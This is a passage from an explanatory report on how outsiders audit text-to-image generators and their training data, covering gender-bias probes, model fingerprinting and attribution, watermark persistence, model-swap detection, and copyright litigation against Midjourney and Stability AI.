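Researchers can compare a large generator's outputs with its training data if that data is public. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in this collection of 400 million images. The software labeled about 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed.

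The researchers then took more than 2,600 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They also generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable pictures per word, and calculated the same share.

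The two shares were closely related. A straight line through the data explained 64% of the variation between words ($R^2$) for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. For CLIP, the figure was between 57% and 71%, depending on which pictures the researchers used to measure its associations. This is good evidence that generators take many of their gender associations from their data.

The relationship between outputs and training data is much less useful for estimating any one share. An $R^2$ of 0.64 leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{1-0.64}$, or 60%, of the spread between words. If the share of women in the data varied between words with a standard deviation of 25 points, an estimate based on the outputs would typically be wrong by about 15 points. This also assumes the auditor knows the regression line, which Girrbach and colleagues could fit only because they had the data. The relationship might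 be slightly closer than these figures suggest, since Stable Diffusion trained on parts of a larger LAION collection than the one the researchers measured, though they expected the data to be similar. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the pictures for each word showed people who weren't white.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the way people write captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its training data for 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, and measured how much further from an even split the outputs were than the data:

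$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, the training pictures were 25% women and the generated ones 10%, so *A* is 40 − 25, or 15 points.

In the training data, 40% of the pictures of engineers showed women when the caption mentioned gender, as in "female engineer", and 10% did when the caption left gender out, the same share as in the outputs. People are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. The prompt "a photo of an engineer" resembles the captions that leave gender out, so the model draws the people usually shown with those captions.

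Across the occupations, the apparent amplification fell as the researchers made the comparison fairer.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All training captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

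These averages leave out occupations that leaned one way in the data and the other way in the outputs, so they understate how wrong a single estimate can be.

An outsider who saw that 10% of generated engineers were women and assumed the same share in the data would have been wrong by 15 points, even though the model had copied the relevant captions faithfully. The auditor of a closed service can't make Seshadri and colleagues' correction without knowing the captions. If a developer's machine-written captions nearly always mention a person's gender, a prompt that omits it will resemble very few of them, and the outputs may reveal little about the data as a whole.

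### One model can give several answers

Suppose 90% of a service's pictures for "doctor" show men. If the model copies the proportions in its training data, 90% of the matching training pictures also show men. If it squares the odds instead, the figure is 75%, because training odds of three men to one woman become nine to one in the outputs. If it pulls proportions towards an even split, the figure is above 90%. All three cases produce the same share of men in the outputs, so that share alone can't be used to tell them apart.

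Squaring the odds is a plausible distortion because of guidance, a technique that most text-to-image diffusion models use to follow the prompt more closely. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. In an idealised version of this process, the odds in the outputs are

$$o_{\text{out}} = \frac{o_{\text{prompt}}^{\,1+w}}{o_{\text{none}}^{\,w}}$$

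where $o_{\text{prompt}}$ is the odds the model learned for the prompt, $o_{\text{none}}$ the odds without a prompt, and *w* the strength of the guidance. If the model draws equal numbers of men and women without a prompt and *w* is 1, the formula squares the odds.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Stable Diffusion's usual guidance setting corresponds to a *w* of 6.5, at which the formula would raise a 60% share of men in the data to 95% in the outputs. Seshadri and colleagues found much weaker amplification.

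Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction in *How I Met Your Bias*, where they changed only the settings used to generate pictures. One of their models had learned from faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, its outputs followed this pattern less strictly than the data did, while strong guidance made them follow it more strictly than the data.

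The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As they increased the number of denoising steps from 6 to 250, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share of women fell to about a quarter of what it had been. Customers of a commercial service can rarely see settings like this, and the company can change them without announcing a new model.

Balanced data does not guarantee balanced outputs either. One of Hu and Pang's models was trained on equal numbers of men and women, but only 46.4% of the faces it generated were men. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) reports the opposite error, with a diffusion model trained on balanced faces generating too many men. According to *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023), how far outputs drift from the training proportions depends on the dataset and its size, and GANs drift less than diffusion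 models. Network depth may also matter. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and Akhtar (2025) argue that deeper networks are more likely to exaggerate imbalances. An auditor who doesn't know the model's design, its settings or the size of its training data cannot reliably choose a correction.

### Bias probes of widely used generators

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for bias probes. Bianchi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion and DALL-E with occupations and personal traits, without mentioning gender or race, and found that the pictures exaggerated existing disparities. Asking explicitly for people who defied the stereotype had a limited effect. Luccioni and colleagues examined about 150 occupations across Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 and found that men and white people dominated. Both teams compared the pictures with statistics about real people, such as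 American employment figures. Roos and colleagues point out about Bianchi's paper that a gap between outputs and the real world does not show whether the model exaggerated its training data or copied it.

Later audits cover more recent models but mostly have the same limitation. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using five neutral prompts for each of 20 occupations. Men made up 77.0% of the people drawn by version 1.5, 77.3% by 2.1, 81.0% by SDXL and 70.1% by version 3 Medium. Women are 48% of scientists in the American workforce, but 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures.

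The share of men also depended on the prompt's wording, and more so in newer versions. Its standard deviation across the five prompts for an occupation averaged 9.6 points in version 1.5 and 13.3 in version 3 Medium. The researchers ran all four models at 512 by 512 pixels, but Stability AI designed the two newest for larger pictures, and this may have affected the comparison. They also generated 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 for five occupations. Men made up 68.5% of these, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models, but the sample was small and used only one prompt.

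Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for photorealistic pictures of people, using four prompts that had almost the same meaning and mentioned no occupation. The two services each produced 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200, and software estimated the gender and race of each person.

| Prompt | Share of men, GPT Image 1.5 | Share of men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
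|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The software classified 96.9% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's images and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as white. Overall, 70.6% of the people in OpenAI's images were men, and 93.7% of those in Google's were women.

These figures cannot be read as shares in the training data. OpenAI's figures for "a human being" and "someone" differ by more than 70 points, with no obvious reason to prefer either. The two companies' models also gave opposite results, although both companies trained on publicly available web material that probably overlaps a good deal. Captions that say "someone" may accompany different pictures from those that say "a human being", as Seshadri and colleagues found for engineers. The companies may also have tuned their models differently.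 Balestrio treats both services as black boxes and does not claim to know the cause.

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) compares Meta's generator Emu with DALL-E, SDXL and another open model, and reports that Emu's images were comparatively gender-balanced across 30 professions. Meta may have trained Emu on more balanced pictures or adjusted the model afterwards.

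The largest of these recent audits measured attractiveness rather than group shares. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) generated 51,300 faces with 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8, using prompts that didn't mention looks. When 550 American adults rated a sample, they judged the faces from all 23 generators that had enough rated pictures to be more attractive than photographs of real people.

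An auditor's conclusion can depend on whether software or people rate the images. On automated scores, the gap between Midjourney's faces and the real photographs shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, but in human ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

Alvero and colleagues had a good control for bias in the scoring software. One automated measure scored white faces above Black ones by 0.61 standard deviations in the generated pictures, but by only 0.23 in photographs of real people. The software's bias can't explain the whole gap in the generated pictures, because it applied to the photographs too. A study of gender shares could similarly run its classifier on photographs of people whose gender is known.

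### Rewritten prompts, filters and tuning

A commercial service adds steps around its model, and several of them can change who appears in the pictures. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to the system around the DALL-E 2 model so that prompts describing a person without giving race or gender would produce a wider range of people. Users soon asked for a person holding a sign, and some of the signs showed words such as "black" or "female", which suggested that the service was adding these words to their prompts.

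The training data was the same the day before the announcement and the day after, but a probe would have given different shares. If a service rewrites a share *r* of its prompts and asks for women in a share *d* of those, the share of women in the outputs is

$$q = rd + (1-r)m$$

where *m* is the share the model would draw by itself. Suppose an auditor sees 30% women. The model might draw 30% women with no rewriting. It might draw 10%, with half the prompts rewritten and women requested in half of those. It might draw none at all, with 60% of prompts rewritten in the same way.

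Sometimes the auditor can see the rewritten prompt. DALL-E 3 has a language model expand every prompt, and OpenAI's interface for developers returned the expanded text with the picture. An auditor could count how often that text specified a woman, and so separate the language model's effect from the image model's. But the pictures would still show how the image model responds to long, detailed prompts, which may match different training captions from the short prompt the auditor typed.

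Google's Gemini provided a clear example of outputs that did not reflect the training data. In February 2024, it drew people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers and as founders of the United States, and on 22 February Google stopped it from generating people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The historical errors were easy to spot, but similar tuning applied to "a doctor" would have produced believable pictures, and an auditor would have had no reason to doubt that they reflected the data.

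Developers can filter a model's training data or its outputs. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) recounts that OpenAI acknowledged bias in DALL-E 2 in June 2022. That month, OpenAI explained that removing sexual and violent pictures from the training data had made the model more biased. The prompt "a ceo" gave mostly men before the filtering and almost only men afterwards. One likely reason is that the filter removed more pictures of women. OpenAI then gave the remaining pictures different weights in training to compensate. So "the share of women in the data" could refer to the pictures OpenAI collected, the ones it kept, or the ones it kept as weighted in training, and the share would differ in each case.

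A filter on finished pictures has a similar effect. If a model draws equal numbers of men and women and the filter blocks 20% of the women and 5% of the men, women make up 46% of what users receive. Such an imbalance is realistic, since Balestrio cites earlier audits of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 that found stricter moderation of sexual and female-specific content than of violent or male-specific content.

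Developers often continue training a generator on people's preferences between pictures. If those people tend to prefer young or attractive faces, the model will produce more of them, whatever the original data contained. Alvero and colleagues note that each new release can change the data, the preference tuning, the filters and the design at once, so they could not tell which of these had changed the faces.

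A company could also choose the proportions that outsiders see in its model's output. Hu and Pang developed PriSampler to stop outsiders from estimating training proportions. It finds a boundary inside the model between, for example, unfinished pictures that will show men and those that will show women, and moves each one to the side the operator wants, without retraining the model. Discarding surplus pictures is simpler, but if a model drew only 10% men, the company would have to discard 80% of its output to reach an even split.

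Whatever the cause, a bias probe measures how the service behaves. Someone who used GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026 to illustrate a website about "a human being" would have received pictures of almost only men, and a regulator or a customer can act on that without knowing what was in the training data. With 400 pictures per prompt, chance would rarely move a share by more than five percentage points. The result applies to the exact wording of the prompt and to the service on the date of the test, so an auditor should record both and repeat the probe after each release.

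## Identifying the model behind an unnamed service

Many services do not name the image generator they run. A company can take a public model such as Stable Diffusion and sell access to it under its own brand. An auditor who identifies the model can use whatever its developers published about its training data as evidence about the service. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION, so a photographer who recognised one of them behind a service could search LAION for their pictures instead of running a membership test.

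This method works only if the auditor identifies the model correctly and the model's documentation is detailed enough to answer the question. Identifying a service as a version of GPT Image would lead only to OpenAI's outline of its data sources, so the method is most useful for the few models whose training data is public.

### Training a classifier to recognise a model

A model fingerprint is a regularity in a model's outputs that identifies the model. The idea comes from camera forensics, where small flaws in a sensor leave the same faint pattern in every photograph. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) reported that GANs also leave such patterns, and that changing only the random starting point for training can change the pattern. According to *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (2024), the pattern depends on the model's architecture, training data and training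 settings. It can be used to distinguish models, but not to determine which pictures they trained on.

Researchers look for fingerprints by generating pictures with known models and training a classifier to identify the source. Xu, Zhang and Shi did this in *Detecting Image Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models in RGB and Beyond* (2024), using 12 generators, including DALL-E 3 and two versions of Midjourney, and real photographs as a thirteenth category. Half of their roughly 10,000 prompts were COCO captions, and the other half were more fanciful prompts written by GPT-4. Their best classifier identified the right source for 90.0% of test pictures, or 91.0% if it also received the prompt, compared with 7.7% for random guessing. One of the researchers, who had long experience with generated images, classified 650 pictures by eye and got 37% right.

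The classifier relied partly on what the pictures showed. When trained on pictures generated from COCO captions, it was 89% accurate on similar pictures but only 69% accurate on pictures generated from GPT-4's prompts. An auditor should therefore send the same prompts to the service and to the reference models.

The researchers also trained separate classifiers to recognise versions and settings of Stable Diffusion.

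| What the classifier had to name | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Version, from 1.1 to 1.5 | 20% | 30% |
| Scheduler (the rule for removing noise at each step), out of eight | 12.5% | 20% |
| Number of denoising steps, out of ten, version 2.0 | 10% | 26% |
| Number of denoising steps, out of ten, SDXL | 10% | 57% |
| Seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), out of ten, version 2.0 | 10% | 99% |

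The main classifier also tended to confuse Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 2.0 and Midjourney 5.2 with 6. This matters because developers often change the training data between versions, as Stable Diffusion's did when they removed near-duplicates for version 2. Given the result for seeds, auditors who make all their reference pictures from a few seeds may end up with a classifier that recognises the seeds instead of the models.

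Later work has done better with a smaller network. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) cut each picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, classified every square and averaged the results. With 750 training pictures per model, they named the right source 98.9% of the time among 25 generators that had all received the same captions. Accuracy was 95.0% on 27 generators whose pictures came from the internet, with varied prompts and unknown settings. The best earlier method they tested reached 62.0% and 57.3% on the two sets.

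Livne and colleagues' classifier mostly uses fine texture. When they added the fine detail from one generator's picture to a real photograph, the classifier increasingly named that generator as they strengthened the detail. Someone could probably forge a fingerprint this way, and the researchers did not test the classifier against people trying to fool it. Classifiers can also use other clues. Xu and colleagues retrained their classifier on blurred pictures and lost little accuracy, and a version that used only measurements of style reached 92.8%.

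Editing can also point an auditor to the wrong model. When Xu and colleagues redrew less than 15% of each picture, accuracy fell from 91% to 65% with a tool based on SDXL, but only to 88% with Photoshop's equivalent. They suspect that the SDXL-based tool made the pictures look more like SDXL's own. A service that uses a second model to retouch or enlarge its pictures could cause the same confusion.

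### Anonymous models on leaderboards

Public image leaderboards show visitors two pictures made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and rank the models by votes. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, showed that the models are easy to identify, without training a classifier at all. For each prompt, they generated 30 pictures with every candidate model and converted them into embeddings. They averaged each model's embeddings to get a centre point $c_i$, and assigned the unnamed picture $I^*$ to the model with the nearest centre:

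$$\hat{M} = \arg\min_{i} \left\| \phi(I^*) - c_i \right\|$$

where $\phi$ is the network that produces the embeddings. This works because a model's pictures from one prompt usually resemble each other more than they resemble another model's.

On 280 leaderboard prompts and 22 models from eight companies, the method identified the right model 91% of the time and included it in its top three guesses 97.5% of the time. With only one reference picture per model, accuracy was about 62%. Using five raised accuracy to about 85% and cost about $5.40 in fees for each picture identified. The best classifier trained for comparison reached 55% on these prompts.

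An auditor can also choose prompts that make the models easier to tell apart. Prompts for oil paintings or anime portraits separated the models well, while prompts for logos and city streets did not. Accuracy was 100% on 30 prompts chosen because they separated the models completely.

The researchers also tried to determine whether one particular model made a picture. They report 99.2% accuracy when they could query all 22 models, compared with 95.5% for always answering "no", since only one picture in 22 comes from the model in question. When they could query only that model, they had to set a limit on how far a picture could be from that model's centre. One such limit correctly flagged 65% of the model's pictures and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. If all 22 models were equally likely, only about a third of the flagged pictures would come from the right one. An auditor who suspects a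 service of running a particular model therefore needs to test other candidates too.

A service could make identification harder by slightly altering its pictures. Naseh and colleagues tried this as a defence for leaderboards. The smallest alteration they tested lowered accuracy from 90% to 75%, and the largest, which was more visible, lowered it to 46%.

### When the right model is not among the candidates

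A classifier that must choose among 25 known models will pick one of them even if the service runs a different model. An auditor therefore needs a method that can also return "none of these", which researchers call open-set attribution.

Livne and colleagues rejected a picture as coming from an unknown model if the classifier's highest score was only slightly above the next one. They trained the classifier on 17 of their 27 generators, treated the other ten as unknown, and repeated this with five random splits. A combined measure of how well the method named known models and rejected unknown ones averaged 0.875, where 1 is perfect. Rejection worked worst for fine-tuned versions of known models, which the classifier confidently assigned to a closely related model.

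*Proto-LeakNet* (2025) rejects pictures but does not name their source. *Face-trace* (2026), a method for generated faces, also sorts the rejected pictures into groups that may each come from one generator. Livne and colleagues tried similar grouping on their ten unknown generators and got seven groups, because the grouping merged some models from the same family.

Adding a new model to the reference set can be simple once an auditor has pictures from it. In *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026), the auditor adds one or a few examples to a database and looks for the closest matches. But a few examples may not be enough for a reliable answer. Livne and colleagues reached an accuracy of about 72% with ten examples from each of nine generators new to their classifier.

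Older error rates may be too low for current services, because *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) notes that much of the earlier work on unseen generators used GANs, which are easier to tell apart than commercial systems. An auditor can estimate a more relevant rate by leaving each known model out of the reference set in turn and counting how often the procedure wrongly attributes its images to another model.

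### Shared components and fine-tuned models

Two models can have similar fingerprints because they share a component, even if they trained on different data. Developers often borrow the encoder and decoder from someone else's model. When Livne and colleagues grouped generators by fingerprint, HiDream landed among the Flux models because it reuses Flux's encoder and decoder. Flux 1.1 Pro, which does belong to the family, landed outside the group. The similar texture of their outputs is therefore not good evidence that HiDream was trained on Flux's data.

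Fine-tuning causes a different problem, because a fine-tuned model really does descend from the one the auditor identified. *CSF* (2026) presents a test for fine-tuned models that needs only prompts and the resulting pictures. It compares how models interpret prompts that combine several ideas, because the way a model interprets them comes from pre-training and tends to survive fine-tuning. The experiments covered 19 models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, Flux and Kandinsky and models fine-tuned from them. Some licences forbid selling fine-tuned versions, so developers have a commercial reason to want such tests, and a service may try to hide its model's origins. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) assumes that an operator may compress the model, fine-tune it or interfere with suspicious prompts.

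If the test identifies the base model correctly, that model's documented training data is still evidence of what the service was trained on, because fine-tuning starts from parameters that already reflect that data. But the base model's documentation doesn't cover data the service added. Suppose a service fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on an illustrator's 40 drawings, none of which is in LAION. The illustrator could correctly identify the base model, search LAION, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the service had not used the drawings.

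### Checking that a certified model is still in use

An audit of a model's training data is useful only while the service keeps running that model. Suppose a regulator inspects a company's records, finds that it licensed every training picture, and approves its image generator. If the company later switches to a cheaper model, the audit no longer applies to the model customers are using. To keep relying on the audit, the regulator would need a way to detect the switch.

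*FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) describes a test of whether a company's image service still uses the generator that an auditor certified. The company first gives the auditor access to the generator, and a contract fixes the model and its settings. The auditor collects pictures from the generator and trains a detector on them. Later, the auditor or a customer can submit a single picture from the service, and the detector accepts it or flags it as inconsistent with the certified generator. Yao and Juarez assume that the company is honest during the first stage but may later swap models to save money, and may try to fool the detector by submitting pictures and observing its decisions.

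The auditor cannot know which model the company might switch to, so FARE learns only from the certified generator's pictures:

1. It cuts each picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The network's first layer predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error, which removes most of the picture's content and leaves fine texture.
2. It creates its own examples of unacceptable pictures by blurring, compressing, cropping or adding noise to certified ones. It also makes tiny changes to certified squares, choosing changes that the network is likely to accept, and trains the network to reject the results.
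3. It gives each square a suspicion score and averages the ten highest to get the score for the picture.
4. It sets the threshold so that only 1% of a separate set of certified pictures would exceed it.

A false positive is a picture from the certified generator that FARE wrongly flags. The table shows the share of pictures from a changed service that FARE flagged at a false positive rate of 1%.

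| Change to the service | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion replaced with models from a broad collection | 99.5% |
| One Stable Diffusion version replaced with another, average | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 replaced with 1.5 | 85.9% |
| Same model, heavily compressed parameters (4-bit) | 98.3% |
| Same model, mildly compressed parameters (6-bit) | 86.4% |
| Same model, 5 denoising steps instead of 20 | 98.3% |
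| Same model, 10 denoising steps instead of 20 | 80.9% |

The last four rows are for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Six other detectors, trained under the same conditions, caught at most 18.4% of the pictures on average in any of the swap experiments. FARE also separated close versions of Stable Diffusion much better than the classifier by Xu and colleagues, which shrank every picture before classifying it. The shrinking probably erased some of the fine texture that FARE uses.

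A regulator should not act on one flagged picture, since FARE would also flag 1% of the pictures from a company that had changed nothing. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, FARE detected a switch between Stable Diffusion versions from a single picture only 62.4% of the time, but averaging the scores of five pictures raised this to 98.3%. Averaging works less well if the company uses the cheaper model for only some requests, since the average then includes pictures from the certified model.

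Attempts to fool the detector mostly failed when changes to the picture had to be hard to see. Even attackers who knew all of FARE's parameters succeeded with at most 0.67% of pictures. With no limit on visible changes, they succeeded with 77.6% of pictures in one setting. Yao and Juarez did not test other strategies, such as altering the cheaper generator to imitate the certified one.

The FARE experiments did not include a commercial service, because an outsider cannot independently confirm which version one is running. Real services update their prompt rewriting, filters and file compression, and the strict contract used in the experiments counts any undeclared change to the settings as a violation. FARE cannot determine whether a change is harmless or provide information about a new model's training data. A positive result would give the regulator a reason to ask for new records.

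### Training on another generator's pictures

A developer can also copy from a rival by training on pictures the rival's model generated. If the rival watermarks those pictures, the watermark may show up in the new model's pictures, much as an image owner's planted mark can. Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if it survives training.

Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, generated watermarked pictures with one model, trained a second model on them, and looked for the watermark in the second model's outputs. Of the three watermarks for Stable Diffusion, Tree-Ring and PRC hide a pattern in the noise from which a picture starts, while Stable Signature changes the decoder that produces the final pixels. The researchers also designed WIAR, a watermark for generators that produce pictures token by token.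 At each step, it randomly divides the possible tokens into two lists and makes those on the "green" list slightly more likely. A picture with far more green tokens than chance would produce probably carries the watermark.

Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, later developed a stronger watermark for diffusion models. They mix one fixed noise pattern $A'$ into the random starting noise $\eta$ of every picture:

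$$\eta' = \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta + \sqrt{\alpha}\,A'$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the pattern and the random noise contribute equally. A small network then learns to recognise pictures generated from this mixture. The table shows how often each watermark was detected in the second model's pictures. The false positive rate is 1%, so a detection rate of 1% is no better than chance.

| Watermark | First model | Second model | Pictures flagged |
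|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring, PRC, Stable Signature | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1% |
| Tree-Ring | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | small diffusion model without compression | 80% |
| WIAR | token-by-token model | same model | 29% to 38% |
| WIAR | token-by-token model | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 52% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, full fine-tuning | 77% |
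| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SANA, full fine-tuning | 97% |

The first three watermarks did not survive even when Meintz and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a single marked picture for 800 passes. They concluded that adding and removing noise in the compressed space erases them. Tree-Ring survived in the small model, which works directly on pixels, but that model's pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels. *BitMark* (2025) reports another watermark for token-by-token generators that persists in models fine-tuned on marked pictures.

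A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a developer avoided training on a rival's pictures. A detected watermark is stronger evidence that the developer used them, but the auditor should first rule out that the service is passing requests to the rival's model. If it is, nearly every picture should carry the watermark, unless the service removes it. These experiments did not cover SynthID, the watermark that Google and OpenAI use. The second models also trained only on watermarked pictures, whereas a commercial developer would probably mix them into a much larger collection.

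*Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, which needs no watermark, for whether a suspect model was trained on a particular generator's pictures. The test relies on the principle that two models trained for the same task on similar data should perform similarly on new data. It was over 99% accurate using pictures from four generators. But the suspects were models for specific tasks, such as classifiers, whose performance an auditor can score directly. An image generator has no single correct output to score, so the result doesn't carry over to image generators.

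### How outsiders learned about Adobe Firefly

The best-known case of a generator trained on a rival's pictures, Adobe Firefly, came to light through people and records. Adobe had promoted Firefly as commercially safe and trained mainly on licensed pictures from Adobe Stock, its picture library. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that the training data also included AI-generated pictures, some of them from Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded these to Adobe Stock, which accepted AI-generated work. Adobe said AI-generated pictures made up about 5% of the training images. Bloomberg's evidence included Adobe's statements and accounts from employees who knew how Adobe developed Firefly.

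Outputs alone would have been weak evidence. The 12-generator classifier's developers plotted 20 pictures from Firefly Image 3, released shortly after the Bloomberg report, to see which known generators they most resembled. The pictures fell close to Midjourney 5.2, which fits the report, but also close to real photographs. In the same plot, pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 fell near Midjourney 6, and pictures from Meta's generator largely overlapped with DALL-E 3's. Similar architecture, similar web data or a shared tendency toward polished pictures could explain any of these resemblances.

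## Court records, disclosure laws and output tests

Outsiders learned what was in Adobe Firefly's training data partly because employees talked to a reporter. Lawsuits can bring out such information without a leak. In American courts, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery, and a judge can order a company to hand over its training data. Three disputes over image generators have gone far enough to reveal both what copyright owners could show from outputs and what they could learn only from records.

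### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California on 11 June 2025. Warner Bros. sued on 4 September, and the two cases have since been combined. The studios claim that Midjourney copied their works to train its models and that its service distributes copies of their characters. Most earlier copyright suits against AI developers concerned training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), whereas the studios focused mainly on outputs. Their complaints include pictures of their characters that they generated with Midjourney.

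The studios also argued from outputs in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that both sides filed that October. The studios wrote that there was "no question" that Midjourney had copied their works, because its service could not otherwise generate so many pictures of them. This is a good argument that the training data included pictures of the characters, but a weaker one that it included any particular film, since CommonCanvas-XL-C learned to draw Spider-Man from Creative Commons photographs. The near-copies of film frames that Marcus and Southen obtained from Midjourney v6 are better evidence of training on particular films.

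In its reply, Midjourney wrote that its models had to train on "billions of publicly available images" from the internet, and it defends this as fair use, an exception in American copyright law. The parties therefore disagree mainly about whether the training was lawful and which works it involved.

The list of works affects how much money is at stake because American law lets a court award damages for each infringed work, usually between $750 and $30,000, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. From outputs alone, the studios could list only works that someone had thought to prompt for and that the service had reproduced. They asked for extra time to add works to the case, writing that only Midjourney had the information about many of them.

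#### The prompts that the studios kept

On 15 June 2026, the court refused Midjourney's request to see every prompt the studios had tried, along with the results. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the studios must disclose the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints and the outputs generated alongside those pictures. The court treated the unused prompts as work product, which is material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit and can usually keep private.

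Trying more prompts makes an accidental match more likely, so a match is less convincing when many other prompts failed. Tushnet, a copyright scholar, objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get the model to produce an infringing picture.

Midjourney can still search its own logs for what the studios' accounts submitted. The court also noted that subscribers had entered tens of millions of prompts associated with the studios' works, and that the parties were finalising a method for sampling them. No outside test has measured how often ordinary customers receive pictures of the studios' characters. Such a sample could show this, but it would not show which pictures Midjourney trained on.

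#### The order of 29 September 2026

The answer to that question should come from the training files. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement between the two sides on how Midjourney will produce them. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) summarises what Midjourney must do:

1. Identify every place where it stores the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, and confirm in writing that these places hold all of the data.
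2. Copy everything, including captions, metadata and any embeddings it has kept, into cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control.
3. Provide a manifest, which is a list of the files.
4. Provide a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that it excluded nothing. A named person must sign it, and the studios can question that person under oath.

The experts can then search for a film frame with the kind of copy-detection software that Somepalli and colleagues used on Stable Diffusion's public data. They can count the copies and check whether the captions name the film. A match in the files would not depend on an error rate measured on another model. The search would also identify works that Midjourney trained on but never reproduces.

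The sworn declaration matters because the studios cannot see what Midjourney leaves out. A search that finds no copy of a film is only as reliable as the claim that the files are complete. Outputs could help check that claim. If Midjourney v6 closely reproduces a distinctive frame that is missing from the files, the studios would have good reason to question the person who signed the declaration.

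The order is not a finding that Midjourney infringed anything. Other artists may learn little from the files, because both sides agreed in 2025 that they would need a protective order to keep sensitive material confidential. The public will probably see only what comes out in rulings or at a trial.

In discovery, the court also ordered the studios to produce documents about generative AI that they have developed or considered developing for consumers and that features the works in the case, including its training datasets. Midjourney wanted more documents and asked for a review. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that Midjourney argued that if the studios themselves train on other people's works, the industry must regard this as fair use.

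Midjourney has also asked the court to dismiss the contributory infringement claim, which concerns its responsibility for what subscribers generate. It relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about internet providers. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. In mid-October, PayAuthors listed the motion as pending. The claim about training does not depend on the motion's outcome.

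### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London in 2023, and the High Court gave judgment on 4 November 2025. Among other claims, the agency alleged that Stability AI had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train the model, that some outputs were copies, that the model itself was an unlawful copy, and that watermarks in outputs infringed Getty's trade marks.

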